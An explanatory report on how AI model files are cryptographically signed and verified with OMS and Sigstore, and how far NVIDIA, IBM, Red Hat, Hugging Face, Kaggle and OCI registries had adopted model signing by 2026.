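# Adoption of model signing on hubs, vendor catalogs and model loaders

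## What is a signed model, and where could its signature be checked?

People share an AI model as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. Smaller ones hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works with. Developers publish these folders in a company's own curated catalog or on hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle where anyone can upload and download models. Model signing means attaching a cryptographic signature to the files so that recipients can check who signed them and whether they have changed since.

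The idea comes from code signing, which does the same job for ordinary programs. Models are harder to check by reading their files. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast episode from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out when they run it. The name on the download page is also unreliable. Maruseac says that several publishers on Hugging Face have models named Llama, after Meta's model family. One is Meta, and the others are security researchers who wanted to prove that a familiar name is not enough. Insiders are also a danger, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern's sabotage of ByteDance's internal models as a real supply-chain attack.

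### Signing and checking, step by step

The common tool is model-signing, an open-source Python library with a command-line program. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first stable version on 4 April. On 25 June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) gave the signature format a name and its own specification, so that programmers can write compatible tools in Go, C++ or Rust. Version 1.1 of the library followed in October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac expected 1.2 soon. The package information for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists its development status as alpha.

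Signing a model goes like this:

1. The software computes a checksum for each file, a short value that changes if the file changes.
2. It writes the path and checksum of every file into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Only someone who holds that key can produce the signature, while anyone with the matching public key can check it.
4. It packs the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them into one small file, by default model.sig, which the publisher stores beside the model. This is a detached signature: the model's own files stay exactly as they were.

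To check the model, the user's software verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the checksums of the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest. Any mismatch makes the check fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The reader downloads the model from Hugging Face, signs it, checks it successfully, then deletes config.json and checks again. The second check fails with the error "Signature mismatch".

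The signature covers a list of files so that a deletion like this one can be detected. If the publisher had signed each file separately, every remaining file would still pass, and the missing one would go unnoticed. Red Hat adds that users could also mix separately signed files from different versions of a model. A list of separate checksums, unlike one checksum for the whole folder, also lets users check only the files they need. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that this is useful because hubs often offer the same weights in several file formats and a user may need only one.

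Anyone who steals the private key in step 3 can sign anything in the owner's name. OMS allows ordinary keys and certificates, but its designers recommend Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need for long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the procedure. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, or an automated workflow proves its identity in a similar way. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The signer's software uses the key once and discards it, and a public log keeps a permanent record of the signature. A publisher can also use the log to spot signatures in its name that it never made, but only if it monitors the log.

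### The expected signer

Anyone who follows Red Hat's example creates a valid signature over IBM's model, under whatever account they logged in with. The tool is working correctly. A signature ties a set of files to a signer, and the user has to decide whether it is the right signer.

A checker therefore needs the files, the signature, and the expected signer identity, meaning the person, organization or automated workflow that should have signed the files. The files and the signature arrive in one download, but the identity has to come from somewhere else, so it is easy to forget. A check without it can still succeed mathematically, and the result looks reassuring. *Santa's signatures part 1* (Moore, 2021) gives the example of a holiday card, which anyone can sign as "Santa Claus". An attacker who replaces a model can likewise sign the replacement and put a new model.sig beside it, with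 a genuine certificate for the attacker's own account.

Signing tools now require users to specify the expected signer when they verify a signature. Cosign, Sigstore's general-purpose signing program, made this compulsory only in version 2.0, as a breaking change listed in Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!*. The model-signing library has default settings for signing but none for verifying because, according to its documentation, "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". Sigstore's guide for end users divides the signer's identity into three parts: which Sigstore service issued the certificate, which login provider vouched for the signer, and which account the signer used at that provider. All three matter because anybody can run a Sigstore service and, with many providers, anybody can open an account. IBM's *Signature verification*, which explains how to check its Granite models,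 accordingly gives both an IBM email address and IBM's own login service, and calls the feature experimental.

Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to post the signer identity that users should expect somewhere prominent that only trusted people can edit. Its example is the Python Software Foundation, which publishes a table of releases with the e-mail address and login provider of each release manager. The same page also recommends a project's README file. This advice is weaker on a model hub, because the README usually sits in the same repository as the weights, so someone who takes over the repository can replace the model, the signature and the stated identity together. A page on the publisher's own website, or a setting that an organization has fixed in advance, does not have this problem.

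A valid signature from the right signer does not prove that the model is the intended one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, observes that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older model from the same signer, perhaps one with a known fault, or a different model, and the signature will still be valid. A careful verifier therefore also specifies which model it expects and, where possible, which version.

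### From the developer's machine to the serving cluster

A company can sign a model's files as soon as training ends or wait until it publishes them. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication, and a signature made afterwards would cover the altered files. A second signature at publication is still useful as a record that the release went through the proper process. A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing, so a developer who doesn't know that the training data was poisoned will sign the poisoned model.

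The hub can next check the signature when the model is uploaded, comparing it against the files that arrived. It can reject a model that fails and show the result on the model's page. It can also sign a model that arrives unsigned, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes. That signature covers what the hub received, which may differ from what the developer trained. Users can then rely on the hub's check or run their own. CoSAI thinks users should verify the signature even if the hub has already done so, and that the hub's check mainly protects the hub itself.

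The model then sits on the hub's servers until a user downloads it, and afterward on the user's disks, sometimes for months. Gan and Ghodsi assume that an attacker could attack the model on the way to the hub, on the hub, on the way to the user, or in the user's storage. A check right after the download detects any earlier tampering, but not changes that a colleague or an intruder later makes to the stored copy.

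For that reason CoSAI would like another check just before a loader (the library or program that reads model files, such as Transformers or llama.cpp) moves the weights from disk into memory. Gan and Ghodsi want this check to happen every time, ideally. Maruseac describes an alternative in which an organization checks the model once, puts it in storage that nobody can modify, and then trusts the storage. This seems reasonable as long as the storage really can't be modified, and it saves the user from reading many gigabytes again at each start. In July 2026, Maruseac still hoped that the large machine-learning frameworks would add automatic checks.

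Companies often serve models to many users on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines. The software is packaged in container images, which hold a program and everything it needs, and a cluster can apply an admission check, refusing to start an image that lacks a valid signature. The model is usually stored outside the image. Kliukovkin describes how KServe, a widely used serving platform, loads it. When a new copy of the service starts, a helper program fetches the model from a storage bucket or a hub and hands it to the server program. By then the admission check is over, and it did not cover the model's files. Only the helper handles every byte of the model, so Kliukovkin argues that the signature check belongs there. A small gap would remain, because another program with access to the same disk space could change the files after the check, and the helper does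 not run again if only the server program restarts.

A model may pass through a hub more than once before it reaches an application. Google, which helped build the model-signing library, noted at its launch in April 2025 that one team typically trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application, and that these teams may belong to different companies. Each team downloads the model from a hub and could check its signature before starting work. But adapting or converting a model changes its files, so the old signature no longer matches and whoever made the change has to sign the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that people who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed copy made by a third party, which the developer's signature does not cover.

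### Other safeguards on the same path

Several other safeguards protect models along the way, and some of them also involve signatures. They answer different questions.

| Safeguard | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Nobody altered the files between the server and the user's machine |
| Checksum | The file is the same one for which somebody computed the published value |
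| Signed git commit | The holder of a certain key recorded this change in the repository |
| Signed container image | A certain signer signed this image, with whatever it contains |
| Malware scan | The scanner recognized no malicious code in the files |
| Model signature | A certain signer signed exactly this set of files |

An encrypted connection protects a model in transit but not from changes after the connection ends, as Sharif notes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It also doesn't detect whether somebody tampered with the model on the hub before the download. A checksum is good at catching broken downloads, but it fails against an attacker who can replace the published value along with the file. The documentation of modelstamp, a small package on the Python index PyPI, gives this limit as its reason for offering signatures.

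Signed commits are the easiest to confuse with signed models. Hubs such as Hugging Face store models in git, which records the history of changes to a set of files and lets users sign each change. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, this gives other people confidence about "the origin of a change". But the signature is stored in the repository's history, so someone who receives the files without that history, from a colleague or an internal server, cannot check it. A model.sig file can be copied along with the model folder.

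A signature on a container image covers a checksum of the image's manifest, as Sigstore's documentation of the Cosign payload format shows. If a publisher packs the model into the image, the signature covers the model too. In the usual KServe arrangement, it covers only the server program.

A malware scan checks a file's content and ignores its origin. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the hub scans every file at each commit. Such a scan can find a program hidden in a model file, but it is unlikely to catch weights that only make the model misbehave, because they contain no code to recognize. A signature does not show that a model is safe either, since a publisher can validly sign a harmful one. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* makes the same point about signed commits, which it says guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

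### Four levels of adoption

How much "Vendor X signs its models" means depends on what happens after signing. Four levels help distinguish such claims.

- A model is *signed* if a signature over its files exists.
- It is *checkable* if a user can obtain both the signature and the expected signer identity.
- It is *checked* if software or a person verifies the signature.
- Signing is *enforced* if software refuses an unsigned or altered model.

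NVIDIA, for example, has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Those models are at least at the signed level, but this doesn't show how many users check the signatures. Sigstore's documentation states that signing doesn't make the software supply chain any safer if nobody verifies the signatures.

A signature can also exist without users being able to check it themselves. In an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user could not check signed commits on a local machine because the site did not publish its users' public keys. The website itself could still mark commits as verified.

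CoSAI's own maturity scale is different from these levels. It starts with protecting the files of a single model, moves on to linking the model's signature with those of the models it came from, and ends with signed statements about how the developer built the model. The scale measures how much the signer has put on record, so a model could reach the top without anybody checking its signature.

A system can check a model's signature without enforcing the result. Kliukovkin's design for KServe, a proposal under review in July 2026, has a warning mode that reports a failed check but still starts the model, and an enforcing mode that blocks it. The enforcing mode also blocks models with no signature. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could alter the model files and delete model.sig, and the altered model would still load.

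## Which vendors sign the models they publish?

NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat all sign models and publish instructions for checking the signatures. NVIDIA uses a company certificate to sign the models it publishes in its own catalog, including models that other companies trained. IBM signs its own Granite models through Sigstore and puts the signature beside the weights on Hugging Face. Red Hat packs models into container images and signs the images. There is little evidence on whether most other large developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, sign theirs.

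### NVIDIA's catalog

The NGC Catalog is NVIDIA's store of models, containers and other software for its chips. NVIDIA signs each version of a model in the OMS format just before publishing it there, though CoSAI recommends signing earlier. NVIDIA describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer signatures. According to a case study in CoSAI's paper, which an NVIDIA employee helped edit, adding signing to the publishing process was "seamless".

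NVIDIA has described the coverage inconsistently. In its announcement, NVIDIA says it has signed all NVIDIA-published models in the catalog since March 2025. In an undated white paper on the security of its AI Enterprise software, it says only that it has "started signing models" in the catalog and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. The white paper may be older, or the goal may include models that other companies publish in NGC.

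Recent catalog entries fit the broader claim. The catalog marks as signed all five versions of NVIDIA's language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which date from December 2025 and January 2026. It also marks as signed all three versions of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* (2026), from March, and both versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which NVIDIA (2026) added in August. All ten versions belong to recent models that NVIDIA trained itself, so they are weak evidence about older entries.

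Some of the ten are quantized, meaning NVIDIA stored the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The versions of Nemotron 3 Super range from about 75 to 230 GB. Each has its own "Signed" mark, so a customer who needs a smaller version can get a signed one from NVIDIA instead of using a third party's copy.

Customers can see whether a signature exists in two places. On the website, the "Signed" badge appears on a model's details page and in its version history. In NGC's command-line program, the list of models has a column named "Has Signed Version", which reads True for signed models. The name suggests that one signed version is enough for a True, so anyone who needs a particular version should look at the version history. Neither the badge nor the column checks the files that the customer has downloaded. For that, NVIDIA gives a manual procedure:

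1. The customer installs the model-signing tool. NVIDIA advises comparing the package with its expected checksum, because an attacker could offer a fake tool under a similar name.
2. The customer downloads the model and then, with a separate command, its signature.
3. The customer downloads NVIDIA's public certificate.
4. The customer runs the tool's verify command on the model's folder, giving it the signature and the certificate. If everything matches, the tool prints "Verification succeeded".

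The verification command in NVIDIA's announcement would probably fail on a model with a valid signature, because it leaves out the word "certificate" after "verify". Without that word, the tool defaults to Sigstore, according to Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, which documents Red Hat's build of the same tool. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a page of product documentation, gives the command with the word included. The signature file's name, result.sigstore, adds to the confusion. CoSAI explains that OMS uses Sigstore's file format even for signatures made with ordinary certificates.

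Step 3 has a more serious weakness because the certificate comes from the same NVIDIA web service as the rest of the catalog. An attacker who controlled that service could supply an altered model with a new signature and a false certificate, and the check would succeed. Customers can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and treating any later change as suspicious until NVIDIA confirms it.

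The procedure is longer for users of NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models. One container can have several profiles, or setups for different hardware, and each profile downloads a specific version of the model. To find the right version, the customer has to look up the profile's 64-character ID in a file inside the container. The customer then downloads that version again from NGC and verifies the new copy. This does not check the files that the container originally downloaded. NIM compares the checksums of those files automatically, but the customer has to verify signatures.

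NVIDIA has also started using OMS to sign agent skills, which are packages that extend what an AI agent can do. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it.

### Other developers' models in the catalog

NVIDIA uses Llama 3.1 as the example for its badge, and its documentation demonstrates the check on the 70-billion-parameter version. Meta trained the model, but NVIDIA signed this copy. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the copy and that nobody has changed it since NVIDIA signed it, but not that the files match the ones Meta released.

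The copy may also differ from Meta's on purpose. The version in NVIDIA's worked example is labeled "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that somebody corrected how the model calls outside tools. A signature by Meta over its original files would not match a corrected version. NVIDIA's signature may then be the most useful one a customer can get, since it identifies the company that chose to distribute these exact files.

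CoSAI's paper distinguishes the producer of a model from its distributor, and names NGC and Hugging Face as examples of distributors. Ideally, the producer signs first, and the distributor checks that signature and can add statements of its own. The customer can still check the producer's signature, and so detect any change the distributor made. If only the distributor signs, the customer has to trust it to have obtained the right files and handled them properly. A company that already runs NVIDIA's software may accept this, but it is a different assurance from one that Meta could give, and a "Signed" badge on a page about a Meta model makes the two easy to confuse.

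NVIDIA also publishes models on Hugging Face. In its announcement and documentation, it promises signatures only for the NGC Catalog, so the copies on Hugging Face may not be signed. The two sets of copies seem closely related, because many version names in NGC start with "hf-" and a short code that looks like a Hugging Face commit ID.

A user might therefore try to check a Hugging Face copy with the signature from NGC. This can work in principle, but only if every file in the manifest is present and unchanged. The NGC folder of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* contains a list of checksums (checksums.blake3) and small JSON files that accompany the weight files. If the signature covers these files and the Hugging Face copy lacks them, the check will fail even if the weights are identical.

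### IBM's Granite models

IBM signs models that it trained itself. When the company released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, Soule and Bergmann announced in *IBM Granite 4.0* that it was signing all 4.0 checkpoints (saved sets of a model's weights) on Hugging Face. IBM repeated the announcement in a separate article about the release.

IBM distributes Granite 4.0 in many other places, including Ollama, Docker Hub, LM Studio and Kaggle, according to Soule and Bergmann. Their announcement says that all Granite checkpoints now ship with a model.sig file, which could mean the copies on every site. However, where it says which site has the signatures, it mentions only Hugging Face, as does IBM's other article. It is unclear whether the copies on the other four sites are signed. The signature from Hugging Face would often be useless on Ollama and LM Studio anyway, because these programs usually run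 converted copies whose files differ from the originals.

The announcement also lists NVIDIA NIM. If NVIDIA signs everything it publishes in NGC, a Granite model there should have NVIDIA's signature. The same model could then have IBM's signature on Hugging Face, NVIDIA's in NGC, and perhaps none elsewhere.

IBM continued signing its Granite models after version 4.0. On Hugging Face, *granite-4.1-8b* has 16 files totaling 17.6 GB. Four hold the weights, at 2.8 to 5 GB each, and most of the others hold the configuration and tokenizer. The signature file, model.sig, is only 11.1 kB because it contains no part of the model. The file list shows the weights as two months old and the README and model.sig as about one month old, so IBM probably had to sign again after editing the README.

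To check such a model, a user first downloads the whole repository with git. An extension called git-lfs has to fetch the weights, because git otherwise leaves small placeholder files, which would fail the check. The user then installs model-signing and runs its verify command with these settings:

- the signature file, model.sig
- the account that should have signed, Granite.Preview@ibm.com
- the login provider that should have vouched for the account, which is IBM's own service
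- two paths to leave out of the check, .git and .gitattributes

The .git folder holds the repository's history, and the .gitattributes file holds git settings. Neither is part of the model. According to Red Hat's documentation, its build of the tool ignores git-related paths by default, so recent versions may not need this setting.

The text of IBM's instructions names version 1.0.1 of the library, but the command below it installs 1.1.1. The text also writes the e-mail address in lower case, while the command capitalizes it. Copying the command's spelling is safer, because a program that compares the two character by character would treat them as different signers. IBM also warns that the feature is still in development and that future changes may break existing uses. It offers signing to "security-conscious users" and hopes for feedback from the community. The launch announcement is less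 modest, as Soule and Bergmann present the signatures there as a sign that IBM follows recognized best practices.

IBM's choice of identity is nevertheless sound. The expected account and login provider are listed on IBM's own website, while the model and signature are on Hugging Face. An attacker who took over IBM's Hugging Face account could not log in through IBM's login service as Granite.Preview@ibm.com to sign an altered model, so the check would fail for a user who follows the instructions on IBM's site. The instructions also use Sigstore's public service, so each signature should appear in its public log. NVIDIA's certificate check does not involve such a log.

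The main inconvenience is that the check covers the whole folder. IBM tells users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any file. If someone downloads only the weights, or changes a setting in config.json before running the command, the check will fail even though there was no attack.

### Red Hat's model images

Red Hat, which IBM owns, distributes Granite models to its customers as signed container images in its own OCI registry. The signature covers the image, including the model. Red Hat explains how to verify the signature in the manual for Trusted Artifact Signer, its product for signing software with Sigstore's tools, using an image of the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 model as the example.

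The customer needs an installation of Trusted Artifact Signer and Cosign 2.2 or later. The customer first downloads Red Hat's product signing key from the Customer Portal and the public key of the signing log, then runs "cosign verify" with Red Hat's key and the image's name. Since the signing key comes from the portal and the image from the registry, an attacker who controlled only the registry could not substitute a false key.

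As in NVIDIA's catalog, the company that distributes the model signs it. Red Hat signs with a key it uses for its products in general, so a successful check shows that Red Hat released the image but not that it contains the model the customer wanted. The customer has to rely on the image's name for that, and Red Hat's example uses the label "latest", which a publisher can move to a newer image at any time. A customer who wants the same model on every machine should identify the image by its checksum.

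Once software has unpacked the model from the image, Cosign's check no longer covers the files on disk. Red Hat's build of the model-signing library can sign an image directly in a registry, attach the signature there, and later compare a local folder with the signed image. It also accepts ordinary model folders and can write the signature to a separate file.

This library, version 1.0.1, is a "Tech Preview", Red Hat's label for features it does not yet fully support. The manual's instructions for the Granite images use Cosign, so the library's existence doesn't show that Red Hat signs its own models with it. Red Hat also publishes models outside its registry, such as *gpt-oss-120b*, a copy on Hugging Face of a model that OpenAI trained. The manual's instructions do not apply to that copy.

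### Other developers and the cloud catalogs

In October 2025, the main folder of OpenAI's original *gpt-oss-120b* release on Hugging Face contained 15 weight files, a license, a usage policy and the usual configuration files, but no model.sig or other signature file. OpenAI could keep a signature somewhere else, as NVIDIA does, but a user who downloaded the model from Hugging Face would not have received one with it.

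Two labels on the same page could mislead a reader. The "verified" label next to the latest commit refers to the commit's signature, and the "Safe" label next to most of the files is the result of Hugging Face's scans. Neither label means that OpenAI signed the set of files that makes up the model. IBM's Granite page also has a "verified" commit, so the useful difference between the two pages is the model.sig file.

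It is unclear whether Meta, Mistral, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, sign the open-weight models they publish. Google helped build the model-signing library, but that does not establish whether it signs its own models. Some indirect evidence suggests that signing was still rare in 2025. In a September 2025 paper with contributors from Google, Microsoft and IBM, CoSAI said that industry partners had adopted OMS, but the paper's only case study is NVIDIA. CoSAI would probably have mentioned other large developers if several had been signing by then. In October, Soule and Bergmann called IBM's signing of Granite a "novel practice". Any of the five developers could have started signing since then.

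It is also unclear whether the models in the large cloud companies' catalogs are signed. In October 2025, IBM said that Granite 4.0 would soon be available through Amazon SageMaker JumpStart and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry, but did not say whether its signature would be included. Amazon sells a signing service, AWS Signer, which CoSAI describes as convenient for companies that already rely on Amazon's cloud. Customers can use it to sign their own software, but that is not evidence that Amazon signs the models it offers. Similarly, a signing service from Google or Microsoft would not be evidence that the company signs the models in its catalog.

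| Vendor | Signed models | Since | Whose key | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | All models that NVIDIA publishes in the NGC Catalog, according to its announcement, including some from other developers | March 2025 | NVIDIA's certificate | model-signing, with the signature and certificate from NGC |
| IBM | All Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, according to IBM; also granite-4.1-8b | October 2025 | Short-lived Sigstore key tied to Granite.Preview@ibm.com | model-signing, with the account and login provider that IBM lists on its website |
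| Red Hat | Container images of Granite models in its registry | No date given | Red Hat's product signing key | Cosign, with the key from the Customer Portal |
| OpenAI | No signature file in the main folder of gpt-oss-120b in October 2025 | – | – | – |
| Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Google | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud catalogs | Unclear | – | – | – |

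## What do public hubs and registries offer?

Anyone can upload a model to a public hub, so the hub's operator knows less about its models than NVIDIA knows about those in its own catalog. Hugging Face, the most popular hub, lets users sign their changes to a repository but does not appear to sign or check whole models. Kaggle, which belongs to Google, took part in a 2025 prototype that signed models automatically at upload. OCI registries, which store container images and similar packages, can keep a signature for any package, including a model.

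### Signed commits on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, every upload or edit is a git commit, and git lets people put any name and e-mail address on their commits. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who commits under Elon Musk's address, which a site like GitHub then links to Musk's profile. The impostor still needs write access to the repository, but an intruder with a stolen access key could commit under a team member's name to avoid notice, as Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) points out.

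Signing a commit works like this:

1. The user creates a pair of keys with GPG, a free encryption and signing program. The e-mail address on the key has to match a verified address on the user's Hugging Face account.
2. The user uploads the public key to their Hugging Face profile.
3. The user signs a commit with the private key and sends it to the hub.
4. Hugging Face checks the signature against the public key in the author's profile and shows the result beside the commit.

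A commit is "verified" if this check succeeds and "unverified" if it has a signature that Hugging Face could not verify. A commit without a signature has no mark. An "unverified" commit may be forged, or its author may have forgotten step 2. Step 1 reduces privacy. In the forum post *Allow huggingface noreply email in GPG keys*, a user complains that signing reveals a real e-mail address because Hugging Face does not accept the anonymous addresses that GitHub allows.

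A signed commit is evidence about who made a change. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) note in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in the same repository, which weakens the guarantee for the model as a whole. Each Git commit identifies a snapshot of the entire repository, so a signature on the latest commit still fixes the contents of every file at that moment. But the signer may only have corrected a typo in the README, and may never have looked at the weights that somebody else uploaded.

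In 2024, for example, Hugging Face's *Commit History* for one model marked the latest commit, an edit to the README, as "verified". The two commits that added the model had no mark, and their author appeared only as "Ubuntu", which is probably the default user name on a rented server. The "verified" mark therefore did not show who had uploaded the weights.

It is also unclear whose key produced many of these marks. People often edit a README in the browser, and the website does not have their private key. Hugging Face presumably signs such commits itself, but its guide describes only keys that users upload. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for another repository shows a row of "verified" commits by an automated account, HuggingFaceDocBuilder. This doesn't show whether Hugging Face signs browser edits, because the account could have its own key. GitHub is more open about its signing. It signs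 commits made on its website with its own key and publishes the public half, so anyone can repeat the check.

If Hugging Face does the same, "verified" on a browser edit means only that the edit came from a logged-in account, so an attacker who took over the account would get the same mark.

Outsiders could not repeat Hugging Face's checks on users' signatures because the hub did not publish users' public keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues found few of the keys on public key servers. Hugging Face's engineers declined to give them access, so the researchers had to rely on the marks on the website. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face's staff replied that they had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for doing so. There is no sign that they have published them since.

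Users therefore have to trust Hugging Face to report the result of the signature check correctly, and an attacker who controlled its website could mark any commit "verified". A publisher can avoid this by posting its public key on its own website, so that users can download the key and run git's check themselves.

The hub also uses the word "verified" for organizations. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), this badge confirms an organization's identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its models. It is probably more useful than a mark on a commit for distinguishing Meta's Llama from an imitation.

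### Does Hugging Face use model.sig files?

Hugging Face stores model.sig files, but there is no evidence that it does anything else with them. IBM includes one with its Granite weights, and users have to check it with a separate tool.

The developer ralphbean proposes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that Hugging Face sign the files it receives and add its signature to the repository. The proposal is for the model-signing project and dates from December 2025 or earlier. A note says that the hub doesn't have this feature and that approaching the company about it is on the OMS roadmap.

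Hugging Face's main automatic safeguards serve a different purpose from model signing. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) lists scans for malware, suspicious code in model files and leaked passwords, along with scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog.

Hugging Face does not seem to have announced support for Sigstore or OMS. Its *Changelog* for 28 May to 30 June 2026 mentions neither, though a single month of entries is weak evidence.

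On 8 June, Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) that automated workflows can upload models without a stored access token, which brings the hub closer to Sigstore's way of working. Previously, a workflow needed a long-lived token, and anyone who stole it could use it until the owner noticed and revoked it.

In the new procedure described in Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the model's owner first tells the hub which workflow may upload, for example a specific file on the main branch of a GitHub repository. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that describes the job. If this description exactly matches the owner's settings, Hugging Face returns a token that can write only to the model's repository for an hour.

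This makes it harder for an attacker to upload a false model, but the person who downloads the model has no signature to check. Hugging Face attributes the upload to a system user and adds a reference to the workflow, so the downloader still has to trust the hub's records.

Signing would take little extra work for publishers who use trusted publishing. The feature uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard way for one service to confirm an identity to another. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, notes that trusted publishing works well with signed records of how software was built because both use OIDC. Sigstore also uses OIDC, so a workflow that can prove its identity to Hugging Face could prove it to Sigstore in the same job and sign the model before uploading it.

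### Kaggle's prototype

The Kaggle prototype left all the work to the hub. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), it was designed to work as follows:

1. The author uploads a model with Kaggle's usual tools.
2. Kaggle acts as the login provider and vouches for the uploader's Kaggle identity.
3. Kaggle uses this identity to get a short-lived certificate from Sigstore.
4. Kaggle signs the model and stores the signature beside it. Sigstore's public log records the event.
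5. Kaggle verifies the signature and shows the status, such as "signed".

Users who don't want to rely on the displayed status can check the signature in a notebook, a small program that runs on Kaggle's servers. They can also download the model and its signature and check them with the model-signing tool. Checking a downloaded copy is the stronger option, because a notebook still depends on Kaggle.

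The signature identifies a Kaggle account, but users still need to know which account is Meta's. OpenSSF is therefore too optimistic in arguing that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. The design's access controls let only authorized users sign for an organization, but these help only if Kaggle has confirmed who owns the organization's name.

Accounts from 2025 disagree on how far the integration of model signing had progressed. In April, Google (2025) was still planning to build the model-signing library "directly into model hub upload flows". In July, OpenSSF wrote that it and its partners had "integrated" OMS into NVIDIA's catalog and Kaggle, but in the same article it called the Kaggle work an experiment and listed the features of a "prototyped implementation". Six days later, *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025)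 described Google as "prototyping" signing with Kaggle and, further down, Kaggle as "actively adopting" the standard. Pearcy's company, HiddenLayer, helped develop OMS.

It is safer to call the Kaggle work a "prototype", since both articles use that word in their most specific descriptions of it. Digregorio and colleagues reviewed several hubs in 2025 and say that Kaggle's security relies mainly on isolated notebooks and standard file formats. They do not mention signatures. Kaggle may have released the feature since then, but there is no evidence that ordinary users now see a "signed" status on its model pages.

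### Models in OCI registries

A hub stores a model as a folder, while an OCI registry stores it as a package. To move a model into a registry, ralphbean recommends copying each file as a layer, the registry's unit of storage. The package's manifest lists every layer with its digest, the registry's term for a checksum. The publisher signs the manifest's digest, as with any container image, so the signature covers the whole package.

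The registry can keep the signature as a separate package linked to the model, so that people can add more signatures over time without changing the model's digest. Adding signatures to a folder on a hub is more awkward. If the hub put its own signature file into a folder that the developer had already signed, the developer's signature might no longer match unless verifiers knew to ignore the new file. To simplify this, ralphbean suggests collecting all the signatures for a folder in a single file, one per line.

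The disadvantage of registries is that models have to be repackaged. Kliukovkin points out that a company with models in ordinary storage has to package them before it can use this kind of verification. ModelPack, an open specification, and KitOps, an open-source tool, are meant to standardize that step so that different programs can read the same package. Any signing tool that works on a manifest's digest should work with these packages. It is unclear how many publishers use these formats for public models, or how many of them sign the packages.

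Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, had its own signing system, Docker Content Trust, when Schorlemmer and colleagues studied it using data up to April 2024. The system was part of Docker's command-line program, and a service called Notary stored and managed the cryptographic material. The tool checked each signature as the publisher made it, so the researchers found no invalid ones. Sigstore's Cosign could also sign Docker images, but Docker Hub had not integrated it well.

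It is unclear whether publishers used this system for models they put on Docker Hub, or whether they sign such models now.

Docker's *sbx kit sign* also documents a newer command, which signs "kits" for Docker's sandboxes, not models. It uses Sigstore by default and attaches the signature to the kit's manifest in the registry, as ralphbean recommends for models. For private kits, the user can skip Sigstore's public log, which would otherwise reveal that the signing took place. Companies with confidential models might want the same option.

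Companies can also run a registry on their own servers with Harbor, an open-source program. The company then controls the registry, so it can decide whose signatures to accept before admitting a model. It is unclear how often Harbor's users do this for models.

### Ollama and ModelScope

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has an online library of models to download. As in an OCI registry, a manifest lists each model's parts by their checksums. The checksums can reveal a damaged download but not who made the model. It is unclear whether the library can store or display a publisher's signature.

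ModelScope, a large Chinese hub from Alibaba, seems to offer less protection than Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* compared several platforms in January 2026 using their official documentation. It found that anyone can upload to ModelScope without verification, and that ModelScope's documentation mentions no automatic scanning. The only protection listed is a warning, shown after the download, about models that run their own code.

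The study did not look specifically for model signatures. A publisher could presumably upload a model.sig file to ModelScope, as IBM does on Hugging Face. Because ModelScope has no verified publishers, users would have an even greater need to get the expected signer identity from somewhere else.

### Should the publisher sign, or the hub?

Schorlemmer and colleagues distinguish registries where the publisher signs, such as Maven for Java software, from registries that sign on the publisher's behalf, such as NPM for JavaScript. Registry signing is easier for publishers because they don't have to manage keys, but publisher signing gives users a stronger guarantee because they can detect changes made by the registry.

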